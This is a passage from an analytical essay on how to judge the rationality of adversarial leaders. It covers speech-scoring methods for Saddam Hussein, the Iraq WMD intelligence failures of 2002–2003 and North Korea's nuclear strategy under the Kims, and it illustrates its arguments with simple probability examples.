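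In operational code analysis, a scorer finds each verb whose subject is the leader or his side, and marks it as a reward (+3), promise (+2), expression of support (+1), expression of opposition (−1), threat (−2) or punishment (−3). In April 1990 Saddam said that if Israel tried anything against Iraq, "we will make fire eat up half of Israel", which scores −2 as a threat. He also said in that speech that if an Arab under attack asked for help, "we will not fail to come to his assistance", which scores +2 as a promise.

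One index subtracts the share of hostile verbs from the share of cooperative ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. These two sentences score 0.5 − 0.5, or 0, which would suggest that Saddam was evenly balanced between conflict and cooperation, although an Israeli listener would have heard both as threats. Scorers use whole speeches so that a few misleading sentences have less effect. If a speech had 20 verbs about Iraq's own actions, 14 hostile and 6 cooperative, the index would be 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4.

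The psychologist Margaret Hermann, who devised leadership trait analysis, found in Saddam's words a strong need for power, high distrust and a strong bias towards his own group. Her findings agree with Post's, but they would have surprised few people who followed Iraqi politics. A more useful study, by the political scientists Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh in 2014, used the captured recordings to check whether public speeches reflect what a leader thinks. They compared Saddam's public and private statements and found that in both he saw the world as hostile and preferred conflict. At least in his case, analysts who scored only the speeches would have got his general outlook right.

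Knowing a leader's outlook is not enough to predict what he will do in a given month. Saddam's hostility was fairly constant, but he invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and conceded Iran's demands two weeks later. Bush's scores were misleading in a different way. Hermann, the psychologist David Winter and two colleagues had found fairly frequent references to friendship and achievement in his speeches, a pattern they associated with seeking peace, but he then fought the Gulf War. Winter explained that people with a strong need for friendship can be warm to those they like and hostile to those they do not. That may be true, but a trait that can lead to either peace or war is little help to a forecaster who doesn't know how the leader regards the other side.

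Integrative complexity looks more promising because it changes over time. The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Susan Bluck studied nine surprise attacks and found that the attackers' statements generally became simpler in the weeks or months beforehand. Even if the pattern is real, it can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 tense disputes end in a surprise attack, and that statements become simpler before 80 percent of attacks but also in 20 percent of the other disputes. An analyst would see 4 true warnings and 19 false ones, so only about one warning in six would precede an attack. Such a warning might justify sending a reconnaissance plane but not striking first.

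### When a ruler frightens his informants

Like any feared ruler, Saddam could learn little from good news if his flatterers were too frightened to report bad news. Suppose a ruler thinks there is an even chance that his army is in trouble, and his officers always report good news when it is true. If they admit to trouble nine times out of ten when there is trouble, a reassuring report should lower his estimate of trouble from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If they are so frightened that they admit to it only one time in ten, the same report should lower his estimate only to about 47 percent, though he may still feel reassured.

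The loss grows as news moves up the ranks. If each of four officials passes on bad news 70 percent of the time, only about a quarter of it reaches the top. Each can hold news back without inventing anything, by leaving out a detail or waiting a day in the hope that things will improve.

A ruler may accept this loss because he fears his own officials. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that a dictator can have good reason to prefer less able advisers, because able ones are better at judging when they would gain by betraying him. Aziz described the result in Baghdad: "It didn't pay to be too popular or smart around Saddam."

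After the war some of Saddam's officials admitted that they had lied to the leadership. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil told him that a provincial governor had said, "we used to lie to the command". The governor had feared that he would look useless, and might lose his post, if he did not talk as the others did. Saddam recalled that even at the worst moments his commanders had told him, "It will get better, God willing," and he praised their morale.

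Whether Saddam's false beliefs count as miscalculation depends on how far back the analysis starts. On the day of the decision, he chose a policy that fitted the reports in front of him. An earlier starting point brings in how he ruled. He had lived through coups and plots, and terror had kept him in power for longer than his predecessors, but it also left him poorly informed. On this view, he accepted poor information in return for a better chance of survival, which was his main goal, and in 1990 he was unlucky.

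The case against Saddam starts earlier, with the fear he had created among his subordinates. He knew it affected the information he received, because in a recorded meeting in July 1984 he had complained that they were afraid to pass bad news up the chain of command. A ruler who knows this should give little weight to reassurance and look for sources that do not depend on his favour. Saddam instead forbade his intelligence services to analyse the United States, so his ignorance was his own doing and does not excuse him.

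The second answer is more convincing for Saddam's beliefs about his army than for his beliefs about Washington. His officers knew the truth about the army, and he had taught them to hide it. Those beliefs were motivated, even if each decision followed sensibly from them. But nobody in the room in October 1990 understood American politics well, so braver ministers would have given him much the same advice about Washington. His fault there was to trust his own judgement about a country he hardly knew, and to stop the people whose job was to study it from telling him what they thought.

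## Iraq and the United States, 2002–2003: two governments misjudge each other

Saddam kept power after the Kuwait war, but in March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew him. President George W. Bush's administration said Saddam was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build a nuclear one. Saddam had destroyed his stocks in the early 1990s and later gave up what remained of the programmes. The invaders found only chemical munitions left over from before the Kuwait war. According to Time magazine, 4,486 American and 318 allied soldiers were killed, along with untold thousands of Iraqis.

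Critics have called Saddam's government irrational because it behaved as if it had something to hide, and Bush's because it fought a costly war to remove weapons that did not exist.

### Could a nuclear-armed Saddam be deterred?

The Bush administration argued that it was not safe to let a man like Saddam have nuclear weapons. In January 2003 Bush told Congress that "trusting in the sanity and restraint of Saddam Hussein is not a strategy". After the invasion he said he would not leave American security "in the hands of a madman". Judis (2006), a journalist who collected such remarks in *Panic Attack*, points out that nobody meant the word clinically. Judis writes that Saddam had miscalculated terribly, but that the European powers had done so too in 1914. In 1990 Jerrold Post had warned Congress against calling Saddam a madman.

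Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on Iraq in the Clinton administration, made a more careful case for war. In *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred* (2002), he accepted that Saddam did not want to die but called him "unintentionally suicidal", because Saddam misjudged his odds and often ignored the chance of disaster. In 1974 Saddam attacked Iraq's Kurds. Iran was arming them, but he believed it would do nothing. The Shah sent in troops, and Saddam had to give up territory. In 1980 he attacked Iran because he expected its new government to collapse, and the war nearly destroyed his own. Pollack feared that Saddam would expect nuclear weapons to keep the United States away while he conquered or blackmailed his neighbours.

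In *Can Saddam Be Contained?* (2002), the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt drew the opposite conclusion from much the same record. They wrote that Saddam had started only two wars in about thirty years, each time when Iraq was vulnerable and the target looked weak and isolated. He had used chemical weapons on Kurds and Iranians, who could not reply in kind, but not on American troops. They also doubted he could use nuclear weapons for blackmail, because carrying out the threat would lead to his own destruction. Even the Soviet Union, with more than 40,000 warheads, had never managed to blackmail the United States. George Tenet, the CIA's director, had told Congress that Saddam was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States unless it threatened his regime.

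Analysts disagreed about how to interpret the crisis of 1994, when Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait and withdrew them after the United States sent reinforcements. Pollack, in *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq* (2003), listed it among five adventures that had nearly destroyed Saddam. Mearsheimer and Walt took it as evidence that threats worked on him. American threats had not stopped Saddam from starting the crisis, but they did make him end it. In a recording from that October, he tells his advisers that his aim is to get the United Nations to lift its economic sanctions.

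Saddam's pattern of testing his opponents and then backing down supports Mearsheimer and Walt's view that he would not have attacked the United States with a nuclear weapon, because he could not have taken such an attack back. It also supports Pollack's view that he would have used a nuclear arsenal as cover for smaller provocations. This behavior is much more dangerous when a ruler has nuclear weapons, since either side might misjudge when to stop.

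Both sides overstated their case. Mearsheimer and Walt saw no evidence that Saddam had failed to weigh his options carefully before invading Kuwait, but later accounts suggest he hardly consulted anyone. In September 2002 Pollack wrote that Saddam had convinced himself the coalition would not go to war over Kuwait. Five months later Pollack wrote that Saddam had expected the Americans to fight, but only with light forces that his best troops could destroy. The difference matters because a clearer threat might deter a leader who doubts that his opponent will fight, but not one who expects to win.

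### Why Iraq did not prove that it had disarmed

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Sanctions would stay until inspectors had verified that Iraq had complied. Saddam at first wanted to restart the nuclear project but soon changed his mind, and he had the weapons destroyed secretly. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes these decisions in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, persuaded Saddam to declare only what the UN already knew. Iraq also destroyed the records, because it expected the inspections to be short and did not want inspectors to find anything that contradicted its first declarations. As a result, it had little proof when it later told the truth.

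Scholars have proposed four explanations for Iraq's evasive behaviour over the next twelve years. Each leads us to expect something different in the records American forces captured.

| Explanation | Why Iraq held back | What its records should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | To make Iran fear weapons that no longer existed | Plans to hint at weapons |
| Cheater's dilemma | Admitting past lies and denying them both prolonged the sanctions | Arguments over how much to admit, and officials who did not carry out orders |
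| Personal security | Inspections exposed the people who protected Saddam | Resistance mainly around palaces and security agencies |
| No credible assurance | Sanctions seemed likely to continue whatever Iraq did | Complaints that concessions earned nothing |

The bluff became the popular explanation because Saddam seemed to confirm it. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared an Iranian invasion, and the interrogator concluded that he had left doubt about his weapons on purpose. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt". In 2023 CBS News still carried a version in which Saddam expected the CIA to see through the bluff and Washington to lift the sanctions.

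The historian Samuel Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. The general later retracted his claim and said that Western press reports had influenced him. Iraq had also spent a decade publicly denying that it possessed banned weapons, and Saddam told his colleagues the same in private. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said in 1998. He may have welcomed any doubt in Iran, but there is no good evidence that he set out to create it.

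The term "cheater's dilemma" comes from the weapons proliferation expert Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020). In May 1995 Saddam's advisers discussed how much to admit about biological weapons. Tariq Aziz thought that admitting to a past programme would help France and Russia argue for lifting the sanctions. Kamil warned against revealing too much. In July Iraq admitted to the programme but denied ever putting the agents into weapons.

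Kamil fled to Jordan the next month and told UN inspectors about the weapons. Iraqi officials hurriedly packed hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face. At the time, it convinced many people that Iraq was even better at hiding things than they had thought. Kamil also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but this made much less impression.

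Saddam's subordinates made matters worse. They feared that a new disclosure would anger him even if he had authorised it, and officials in different parts of the government contradicted one another. In a later seminar, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) argued that in the last months before the war, new admissions of past deception would still have strengthened the case for invading, and the government still struggled to make its own people cooperate with the inspectors.

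Helfont describes research by Gregory Koblentz that supports the explanation that Saddam was protecting his personal security. Saddam had given the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from coups. To explain its past deceptions, Iraq would have had to open that agency to inspectors. Saddam's fear of doing so was reasonable, because American intelligence had penetrated the inspection programme and the United States had already tried to organise a coup. This fear explains his resistance from 1996 to 1998, when inspectors asked to enter his palaces, better than it explains his decisions in 1991.

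Pauly's own explanation is that nobody convincingly promised Saddam relief if he complied. Giving in did not seem to bring safety, just as it doesn't when threats come from a leader who seems very mad. Harsher sanctions would therefore hurt Iraq more without giving Saddam any more reason to cooperate. As early as August 1991, he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread".

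American officials later confirmed Saddam's suspicion. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and that October Congress made his removal official policy. He told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing.

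The captured records support the last three explanations much better than the bluff, and those three are compatible. Iraq concealed its past because it feared punishment for admitting it, and it stopped trying to satisfy the inspectors when it concluded that sanctions would continue anyway. Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in late 2002. A contributor to The Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argues that he did so because the American military build-up had finally made the threat of invasion credible. Hans Blix, who led the new inspections, recalled an "almost frantic" effort by Iraqi officials to find evidence for him, but the only banned weapons they had left to hand over were missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres.

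Pollack asked in February 2003 whether anyone else on earth, in Saddam's place, would fail to turn his country "inside out" to prove his innocence. By then, doing so would probably not have saved him. Bush had said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go". In February 2003 an Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors told Blix, "Whatever we do, it is a done deal." In March Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country.

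Saddam himself may have been more hopeful. In The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, a former CIA officer who was in touch with an Iraqi official before the war says Saddam "really couldn't believe" the United States would go so far. Saddam also greatly overestimated the CIA. If he assumed it already knew he had disarmed, he would naturally have seen the American demands as a pretext, and might have thought he could still make a deal.

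Saddam miscalculated when he destroyed the evidence in 1991. He wanted to end the sanctions and expected inspectors to leave quickly if they found nothing. His later belief that Washington would not reward him was largely correct. His expectation that he would survive was less well founded, since he had long discouraged his intelligence services from studying American intentions. But no policy open to him in early 2003 was likely to keep him in power.

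### What the CIA's analysts missed

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. In an account that reproduces these findings, a former Clinton official writes that analysts had been telling officials like him much the same for years (Brookings, 2016).

The CIA examined its mistake in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret 16-page review from January 2006 that was later released. The review was mainly about the analysts. According to a passage in the National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), they had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed and whether what it was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate. The review also covered how badly Saddam had misjudged the inspectors and foreign governments (Pincus,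 2012).

The review concluded that analysts had focused on weapons, which mattered most to Americans, and had thought less about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?* quotes the review as listing reputation, security, technological capabilities and status. Analysts had detected real deceptions but misread the reasons for them. They then took Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" steps towards openness as further proof that it could hide things, according to passages in Time.

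Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has weapons, and that it would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time if it had them and 10 percent of the time if it did not. When Iraq obstructs them, the analyst's estimate rises from 50 to 90 percent. But if an Iraq without weapons would still obstruct inspectors 80 percent of the time, to protect Saddam from a coup or to hide old lies, the same behaviour raises the estimate only to about 53 percent. The analyst can avoid reading too much into the obstruction, even without better spies, by asking how Iraq would behave if it had no weapons.

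US officials made the same mistake with particular pieces of evidence. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN that intercepted conversations showed Iraqis clearing out a site before an inspection. Helfont writes that the Iraqis feared that residue from a long-abandoned programme would make it look active.

Before the war, Saddam refused to let weapons scientists leave Iraq for questioning, and many Americans took this as confirmation that he was hiding a programme. In *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wright argues for cognitive empathy by suggesting other possible reasons for the refusal. The scientists might have known about past crimes or might have defected, and giving in might have humiliated Saddam in front of Iran and Saudi Arabia. Wright says that people who suggested such things in 2003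 risked being shouted down as apologists for Saddam, and he complains that the same still happens to anyone who tries to see how the Russian or Iranian government views a dispute.

The list of innocent explanations should have made analysts less certain, even though it did not show that any of them was true and Saddam had lied about his weapons before. Wright also claims, much more speculatively, that the United States might have avoided the war if enough Americans had combined this kind of thinking with mindfulness, by which he means noticing one's own thoughts as they arise. This could be true only if a mistaken belief about weapons led Bush to invade, which scholars dispute.

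### Was the American decision rational?

Few prominent Americans called Bush mad in 2002. Congress authorised the war by large majorities, and Mearsheimer and Walt complained that even many opponents of an invasion accepted that Saddam was beyond deterrence. The four questions apply to Washington as much as to Baghdad, and scholars have answered them very differently.

Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists then at Yale, argue that the invasion was a rational preventive war based on a mistake. A nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam from any later attempt to remove him, while the United States expected to lose little in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. If the United States could have seen every Iraqi laboratory, it could have deterred Saddam from starting a programme by threatening to attack as soon as he did. Because it could not see them all, it had to choose between risking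 an unnecessary war and risking that it would discover an Iraqi bomb too late.

Suppose a nuclear-armed Iraq would cost the United States 100 and a war to prevent it would cost 10. If *q* is the chance that Iraq will get a bomb without a war, invading is worthwhile when

100*q* > 10,

that is, when *q* is above 0.1. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American officials fear that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. If that raised the loss to 400, the threshold would fall to 0.025. Debs and Monteiro explain American restraint towards North Korea in the same way. It had a real nuclear programme, but it could inflict terrible damage with conventional weapons, and the United States had few military options against it even before it got the bomb. If a war would cost 80 and a North Korean bomb only 50, attacking makes no sense even when the bomb is certain.

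Debs and Monteiro also call the invasion a model application of the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. Under this doctrine, officials should treat a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe as a certainty. That fits poorly with their claim that the decision was rational. If the chance is 1 percent, a war that causes a loss of 10 is worthwhile only if it prevents a loss of more than 1,000, but someone who treats that chance as a certainty would fight to prevent a loss of 11.

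David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) argues that both governments deluded themselves, and that the Bush administration's belief that Saddam was uniquely evil made a settlement impossible. Replying to Debs and Monteiro on The Duck of Minerva, Lake says he cannot find the uncertainty their theory requires, because nearly everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. He adds that the Clinton administration had not shared this belief, but the former Clinton official's account suggests the two administrations differed less than he claims. Lake also accepts that Saddam was bluffing Iran, which is the weakest part of his account.

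His strongest objection is that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but gave little thought to governing Iraq afterwards. If the occupation raises the cost of the war in the example from 10 to 60, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.6, or from 0.025 to 0.15 if the loss is 400. In a comment on Lake's post, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders offers an explanation that does not require stupidity or deceit. In her account, Bush disdained nation-building and wanted to remove the regime while leaving most Iraqi institutions in place, so he never counted the cost of rebuilding them. She suspects that Al Gore, who thought nation-building essential to any such war, might have stayed out for that reason.

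But better forecasts were available. In a 2004 review for the CIA, a team of retired intelligence officers called the Kerr Group found that the agencies' pre-war assessments of Iraq's politics and culture had been largely accurate but had had little or no effect on policy. The belief that the war would be cheap therefore looks more motivated than the belief in hidden weapons. Saddam's past concealment of weapons gave officials some reason to suspect he was hiding them again, but no one in Baghdad was concealing the divisions in Iraqi society.

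Mearsheimer and Rosato think the decision to invade fails both parts of their test, credible theory and open deliberation. They argue that it relied partly on the theory that the United States could impose democracy by force, and partly on the domino theory that democracy would then spread to Iraq's neighbours. They call both theories "noncredible" in a passage that The Misesian quotes. According to The American Conservative, they accept other theories behind the policy, including the theory that democracies do not fight each other. They also think that a small clique took over the decision, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* puts it, and that Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, shut down debate.

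Keren Yarhi-Milo disagrees with Mearsheimer and Rosato on both points. She argues that Bush and his advisers had real conversations and followed a clear theory that only a preventive war would stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. So their verdict on the theory depends on what Bush was mainly trying to achieve.

Historians also disagree about why the United States invaded. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Joseph Stieb (2023) sorts them into two schools. The security school holds that the administration acted mainly to prevent another attack after 11 September. The hegemony school holds that it used Iraq's supposed weapons as a pretext for a war to preserve American dominance, in some versions by spreading democracy. The security school relies heavily on what officials have said about their motives. The hegemony school distrusts those statements, because officials have good reason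 to deny grander aims, and gives more weight to what they wanted before 2001.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Private estimates would help most in deciding whether Debs and Monteiro or Lake is right. If Bush's advisers privately discussed the odds that Iraq had a nuclear programme, they were acting under uncertainty, as Debs and Monteiro argue. If they never considered that it might not have one, Lake is right. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a second reply, Debs and Monteiro argue that most leaders in Bush's position could have justified the war, given what might happen if Iraq built a bomb undetected. That would count against a bias peculiar to Bush, but a whole establishment can share a bias. Pollack later concluded in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the intelligence agencies had overestimated Iraq's programmes and that the administration had exaggerated even those estimates.

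The officials' reaction to the inspections is also evidence. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A government that was honestly unsure should have lowered its estimate at least a little and considered giving the inspectors more time. There was a reason not to wait, since the Pentagon had warned that it could not keep its troops ready through the summer heat. But there is little sign that ElBaradei's report changed the administration's estimate, and it invaded less than two weeks later. Richard Haass, a senior State Department official, recalled that when he tried to discuss Iraq with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in July 2002, she told him to save his breath because Bush had already decided.

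To test Mearsheimer and Rosato's charge that deliberation was closed, historians need to know whether the unwelcome forecasts reached Bush. The fault lay in his judgement if he saw them and dismissed them, but in the process if Cheney or Rumsfeld kept them from him. Stieb notes that scholars can still see only a fraction of the American documents. They know more about what Saddam told his advisers in private than about what Bush told his.

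## North Korea's Kims: strange conduct and a consistent aim

Kim Jong Il ruled North Korea from 1994 until his death in December 2011, and his son Kim Jong Un has ruled it since. Foreign officials have called both men crazy or irrational. Both pursued nuclear weapons in defiance of sanctions and threats of attack, as the United States wrongly suspected Saddam of doing in 2003. American forces captured Saddam's private records, but nobody has captured the Kims', so analysts have to judge them mainly by their conduct.

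### Officials who thought the Kims irrational

Kim Jong Il's behaviour made it easy to call him irrational. In 1978, when he oversaw the film industry for his father, Kim Il Sung, his agents kidnapped a South Korean actress and then her former husband, a well-known director. The couple secretly taped him explaining lucidly that North Korean films were dull and that he wanted help to improve them. He had pursued an ordinary aim by criminal means. Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, met him in October 2000 and found him practical and decisive, but his country's reputation hardly changed. A long-time Korea watcher recalled in NK News' *Nikki Haley is wrong* having heard talk of North Korean "irrationality" for three decades, often from people in power.

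This talk mattered most in 2017, when Kim Jong Un was developing missiles that could reach the United States. On 6 March North Korea fired at least four missiles towards Japan. China proposed a return to talks, but Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, dismissed the idea two days later. "We are not dealing with a rational person," she said, according to The National's *US- North Korea talks unlikely because Kim Jong-UN is 'irrational'* (2017). The news site Rappler also quotes her saying that with any other country "we would be talking about that".

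President Trump was less consistent. That spring, according to The Conversation, he called Kim a "smart cookie" and said "I hope he's rational". In September he told the UN that Kim was on a suicide mission, then wrote on Twitter that Kim was "obviously a madman" who didn't mind starving or killing his people.

Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, had written that the United States could tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons as it had tolerated Soviet ones. In August H. R. McMaster, who held the same job under Trump, said on television that she was wrong. He asked how "classical deterrence theory" could apply to such a regime. The American Conservative's *North Korea and McMaster's Deterrence Dishonesty* reproduces the exchange. According to Business Insider's *McMaster thinks North Korea can't be stopped from attacking the US*, he pointed to the regime's "unspeakable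 brutality against its own people" and its murder of opponents, including members of Kim's family. In October he said that "accept and deter is unacceptable" (Joshua Pollack, *From LeMay to McMaster*, 2017).

If Kim could not be deterred, the remaining options were disarmament and force. When an interviewer asked McMaster on 5 August about plans for preventive war, he said the options had to include a military one, though he hoped to avoid "a very costly war" (*McMaster*, Military.com, 2017). By January 2018 the White House had stopped considering Victor Cha for ambassador to South Korea, partly because he had misgivings about using force. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, concluded that the administration's interest in a strike was "all too real". A writer in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, called a preventive attack "a very bad idea".

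Kim's brutality was a weak reason for McMaster to doubt that he could be deterred. Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong killed far more of their own people than Kim has, and neither attacked the United States with nuclear weapons. A ruler who murders relatives to stay in power presumably wants to stay in power, so an opponent can try to deter him by threatening his rule.

McMaster's better argument did not depend on Kim being mad. He feared that Kim might threaten to destroy Los Angeles unless the United States abandoned South Korea, according to Defense One's *The World According to H.R. McMaster* (2018). The former diplomat James Jeffrey defended this reasoning. An article from the Washington Institute points out that unification on its own terms had long been Pyongyang's official policy, and that Kim Il Sung sacrificed perhaps a million Koreans for it after invading the South in 1950. On this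 view, Kim Jong Un reasons well and is dangerous because of what he wants. The threat to Los Angeles would still be hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy him, but even a small chance of losing an American city might delay American help for Seoul.

### The CIA's assessment and the logic of the bomb

At a public conference on 4 October 2017, Yong Suk Lee, a senior official in the CIA's Korea Mission Center, contradicted the president by calling Kim a rational actor. Lee said that Kim hoped for a long reign and a peaceful death "in his own bed", according to KSHB's *Kim Jong Un isn't crazy, CIA says*. Lee thought Kim's long-term aim was an agreement with the United States that would remove American forces from the peninsula. VOA's *US Intelligence Officials Call North Korean Leader 'Very Rational'* adds that intelligence officials saw the tests as a way to gain room to manoeuvre.

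Lee did not publish the intelligence behind his judgement, but the goal he described fits decades of North Korean conduct. North Korea is poor, its Soviet ally collapsed in 1991, and it faces an alliance of South Korea and the United States. Saddam had no nuclear weapons to deter the invasion that removed him from power in 2003. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya agreed that same year to give up his weapons programmes, and in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO bombing. North Korean officials publicly cited Libya as a warning against disarming.

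A small and unreliable arsenal can be enough to deter a much stronger enemy. Suppose an American president values Kim's removal at 100 and expects the harm from a conventional war to be 80, mostly because North Korean artillery can shell Seoul. Attacking has a net value of 20. If losing an American city would add 2,000 to the harm, attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of that loss exceeds 1 percent. Kim therefore needs American leaders to think that one of his missiles might work, and tests help convince them.

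Building the missiles could itself provoke an attack, so Kim had to compare a temporary danger with a permanent one. Suppose that without long-range missiles he faced a 2 percent chance each year that foreigners would overthrow him, and that with them the chance fell to 0.5 percent. Over 40 years, his chance of avoiding overthrow would be about 45 percent without the missiles and 82 percent with them. Even if a year of testing carried a 20 percent risk of a war that would end his rule, his chance with the missiles would still be about 65 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a man in his thirties who hoped to rule until he died of old age might accept a year of high risk.

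### From missile tests to summits

In 2017 Kim tested his first intercontinental missiles, fired others over Japan, and exploded his most powerful nuclear device so far. On 29 November he tested a larger missile and declared his nuclear force complete. Five weeks later he offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and on 12 June 2018 he met Trump in Singapore. To many observers he seemed to have changed from a madman into a statesman within months.

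Kim Jong Un's turn from missile tests to talks in 2018 looks much less strange if he wanted to bargain from strength. Talks in early 2017 might have frozen his programme before he had a missile that could reach the American mainland. By 2018 he had something to offer, and he could stop testing for a while without losing what he had gained.

Kim's beliefs are harder to establish. Mike Pompeo, the CIA's director, worried in January 2018 that Kim "may not be getting really good accurate information", because it was dangerous for officials to bring him bad news (The Washington Times (2018)). Lee had said that Kim feared neither a U.S. strike nor abandonment by China. If so, Kim may have underestimated how seriously the White House was considering an attack. He could, however, read Trump's threats on Twitter, where his officials could not censor them.

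A leader can still misread a threat that is accurately relayed to him. In June 2002, George W. Bush warned about "unbalanced dictators with weapons of mass destruction". According to the research described in The Conversation, Saddam did not think he was unbalanced and knew he had no such weapons, so he concluded that Bush was threatening Kim Jong Il.

Kim has a fairly good record of revising his decisions. In August 2017 his generals presented a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. He said he would wait and watch what the Americans did, and he never carried out the plan. In May 2018, after Vice President Mike Pence said Kim might end like Gaddafi if he made no deal, a North Korean official insulted Pence and Trump cancelled his summit with Kim. Within a day North Korea replied that it was still willing to meet, and the summit went ahead.

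Kim miscalculated at the second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019. He offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for relief from the most damaging sanctions, but Trump refused and Kim left without a deal. They met once more that June, on the border between the two Koreas. Diplomacy had not brought Kim what he wanted on his terms, so he went back to expanding his arsenal and sought support from Moscow and Beijing.

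### Terror at home and caution abroad

Much of the case for Kim's madness rests on his treatment of his own elite. In December 2013 he had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, executed. Many outsiders had considered Jang the country's second most powerful man. State media called him a "traitor for all ages" and accused him of planning a coup, a charge outsiders cannot verify. By 2017, a South Korean think tank estimated that Kim had ordered at least 340 executions, 140 of them of senior officials. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *North Korea's Kim 'very rational', says CIA*, Lee also cited the murder of Kim's half-brother in Malaysia in February 2017 as a sign that Kim was focused on staying in power. North Korea denies ordering the killing.

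Kim had inherited power at about 27, with little experience, and the older men around him had their own followers. Jang had his own network and close ties to China, and killing him publicly warned everyone else. The purges helped Kim keep power even if Jang had plotted nothing. They also made officials less likely to give him honest advice, as Saddam's purges did.

Kim has taken risks abroad but has stopped short of war. In August 2015 landmines wounded two South Korean soldiers near the border, and the two armies exchanged fire. Kim put front-line troops on a war footing, then settled for talks in which his officials expressed regret for the injuries. This suggests that he feared the consequences of going further, since South Korea and the United States could strike back, unlike his victims at home.

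### Where Kim stands in 2026

Kim has made his arsenal harder to bargain away. A law of September 2022 set out when North Korea would use nuclear weapons, and a year later its parliament wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution. In October 2024 he began sending troops to help Russia fight Ukraine, more than 10,000 at first. In September 2025 South Korean intelligence estimated that about 2,000 had died. In return Kim has obtained money, oil, military technology and a treaty that Han describes in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) as a de facto alliance. The exchange was ruthless towards the soldiers but useful to Kim, and the fighting was thousands of miles from his border.

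Han estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make material for 7 to 18 more each year. He argues that the programme has outgrown its original purpose of survival and that Kim now wants to coerce South Korea, using long-range missiles to delay American intervention. McMaster feared something close to this. The size of the arsenal and the rehearsals of battlefield strikes support Han, since a ruler who wanted only to deter an invasion could stop building sooner. But even such a ruler would want many weapons if he expected his enemy to destroy most of them in a first strike.

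The evidence about conquest is mixed. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that Kim has abandoned reunification as a goal and that the constitution his government put online in November 2026 treats South Korea as a separate country. This could mean he has given up his grandfather's ambition, but he has also said he would occupy the South if war broke out.

That same month Trump visited China and offered to meet Kim. Kim did not respond publicly, but the Wall Street Journal reported that he had set conditions Washington could not accept, according to the South Korean newspaper article *트럼프 만남 제안에, 김정은 조건 걸어 무산* (조, 2026). Edward Howell, an Oxford scholar interviewed in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026), thinks Kim will talk only if the United States accepts North Korea as a nuclear state. Days later Kim toured two factories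 for nuclear material and called his nuclear status "an irreversible reality" (The Pioneer's *Kim Jong Un vows to strengthen North Korea's nuclear arsenal*). Panda (2026) suggests in *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* that the visit may also have indicated what kind of arms-control talks Kim would accept.

### Whether survival proves anything

Kim has now ruled for almost fifteen years, which is only weak evidence that he knows what he is doing, though many people take it as proof. If a reckless ruler runs a 3 percent risk of catastrophe each year and a careful one 0.5 percent, the reckless ruler still has a 63 percent chance of lasting fifteen years, compared with 93 percent for the careful one. An analyst who began with even odds should then be only about 59 percent confident that Kim is careful.

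The family's 78 years in power look more impressive, since a reckless dynasty would have only a 9 percent chance of lasting that long. But the three Kims are different men, and the first, Kim Il Sung, nearly lost power after he invaded the South in 1950. American-led forces occupied most of his country before the Chinese army saved him.

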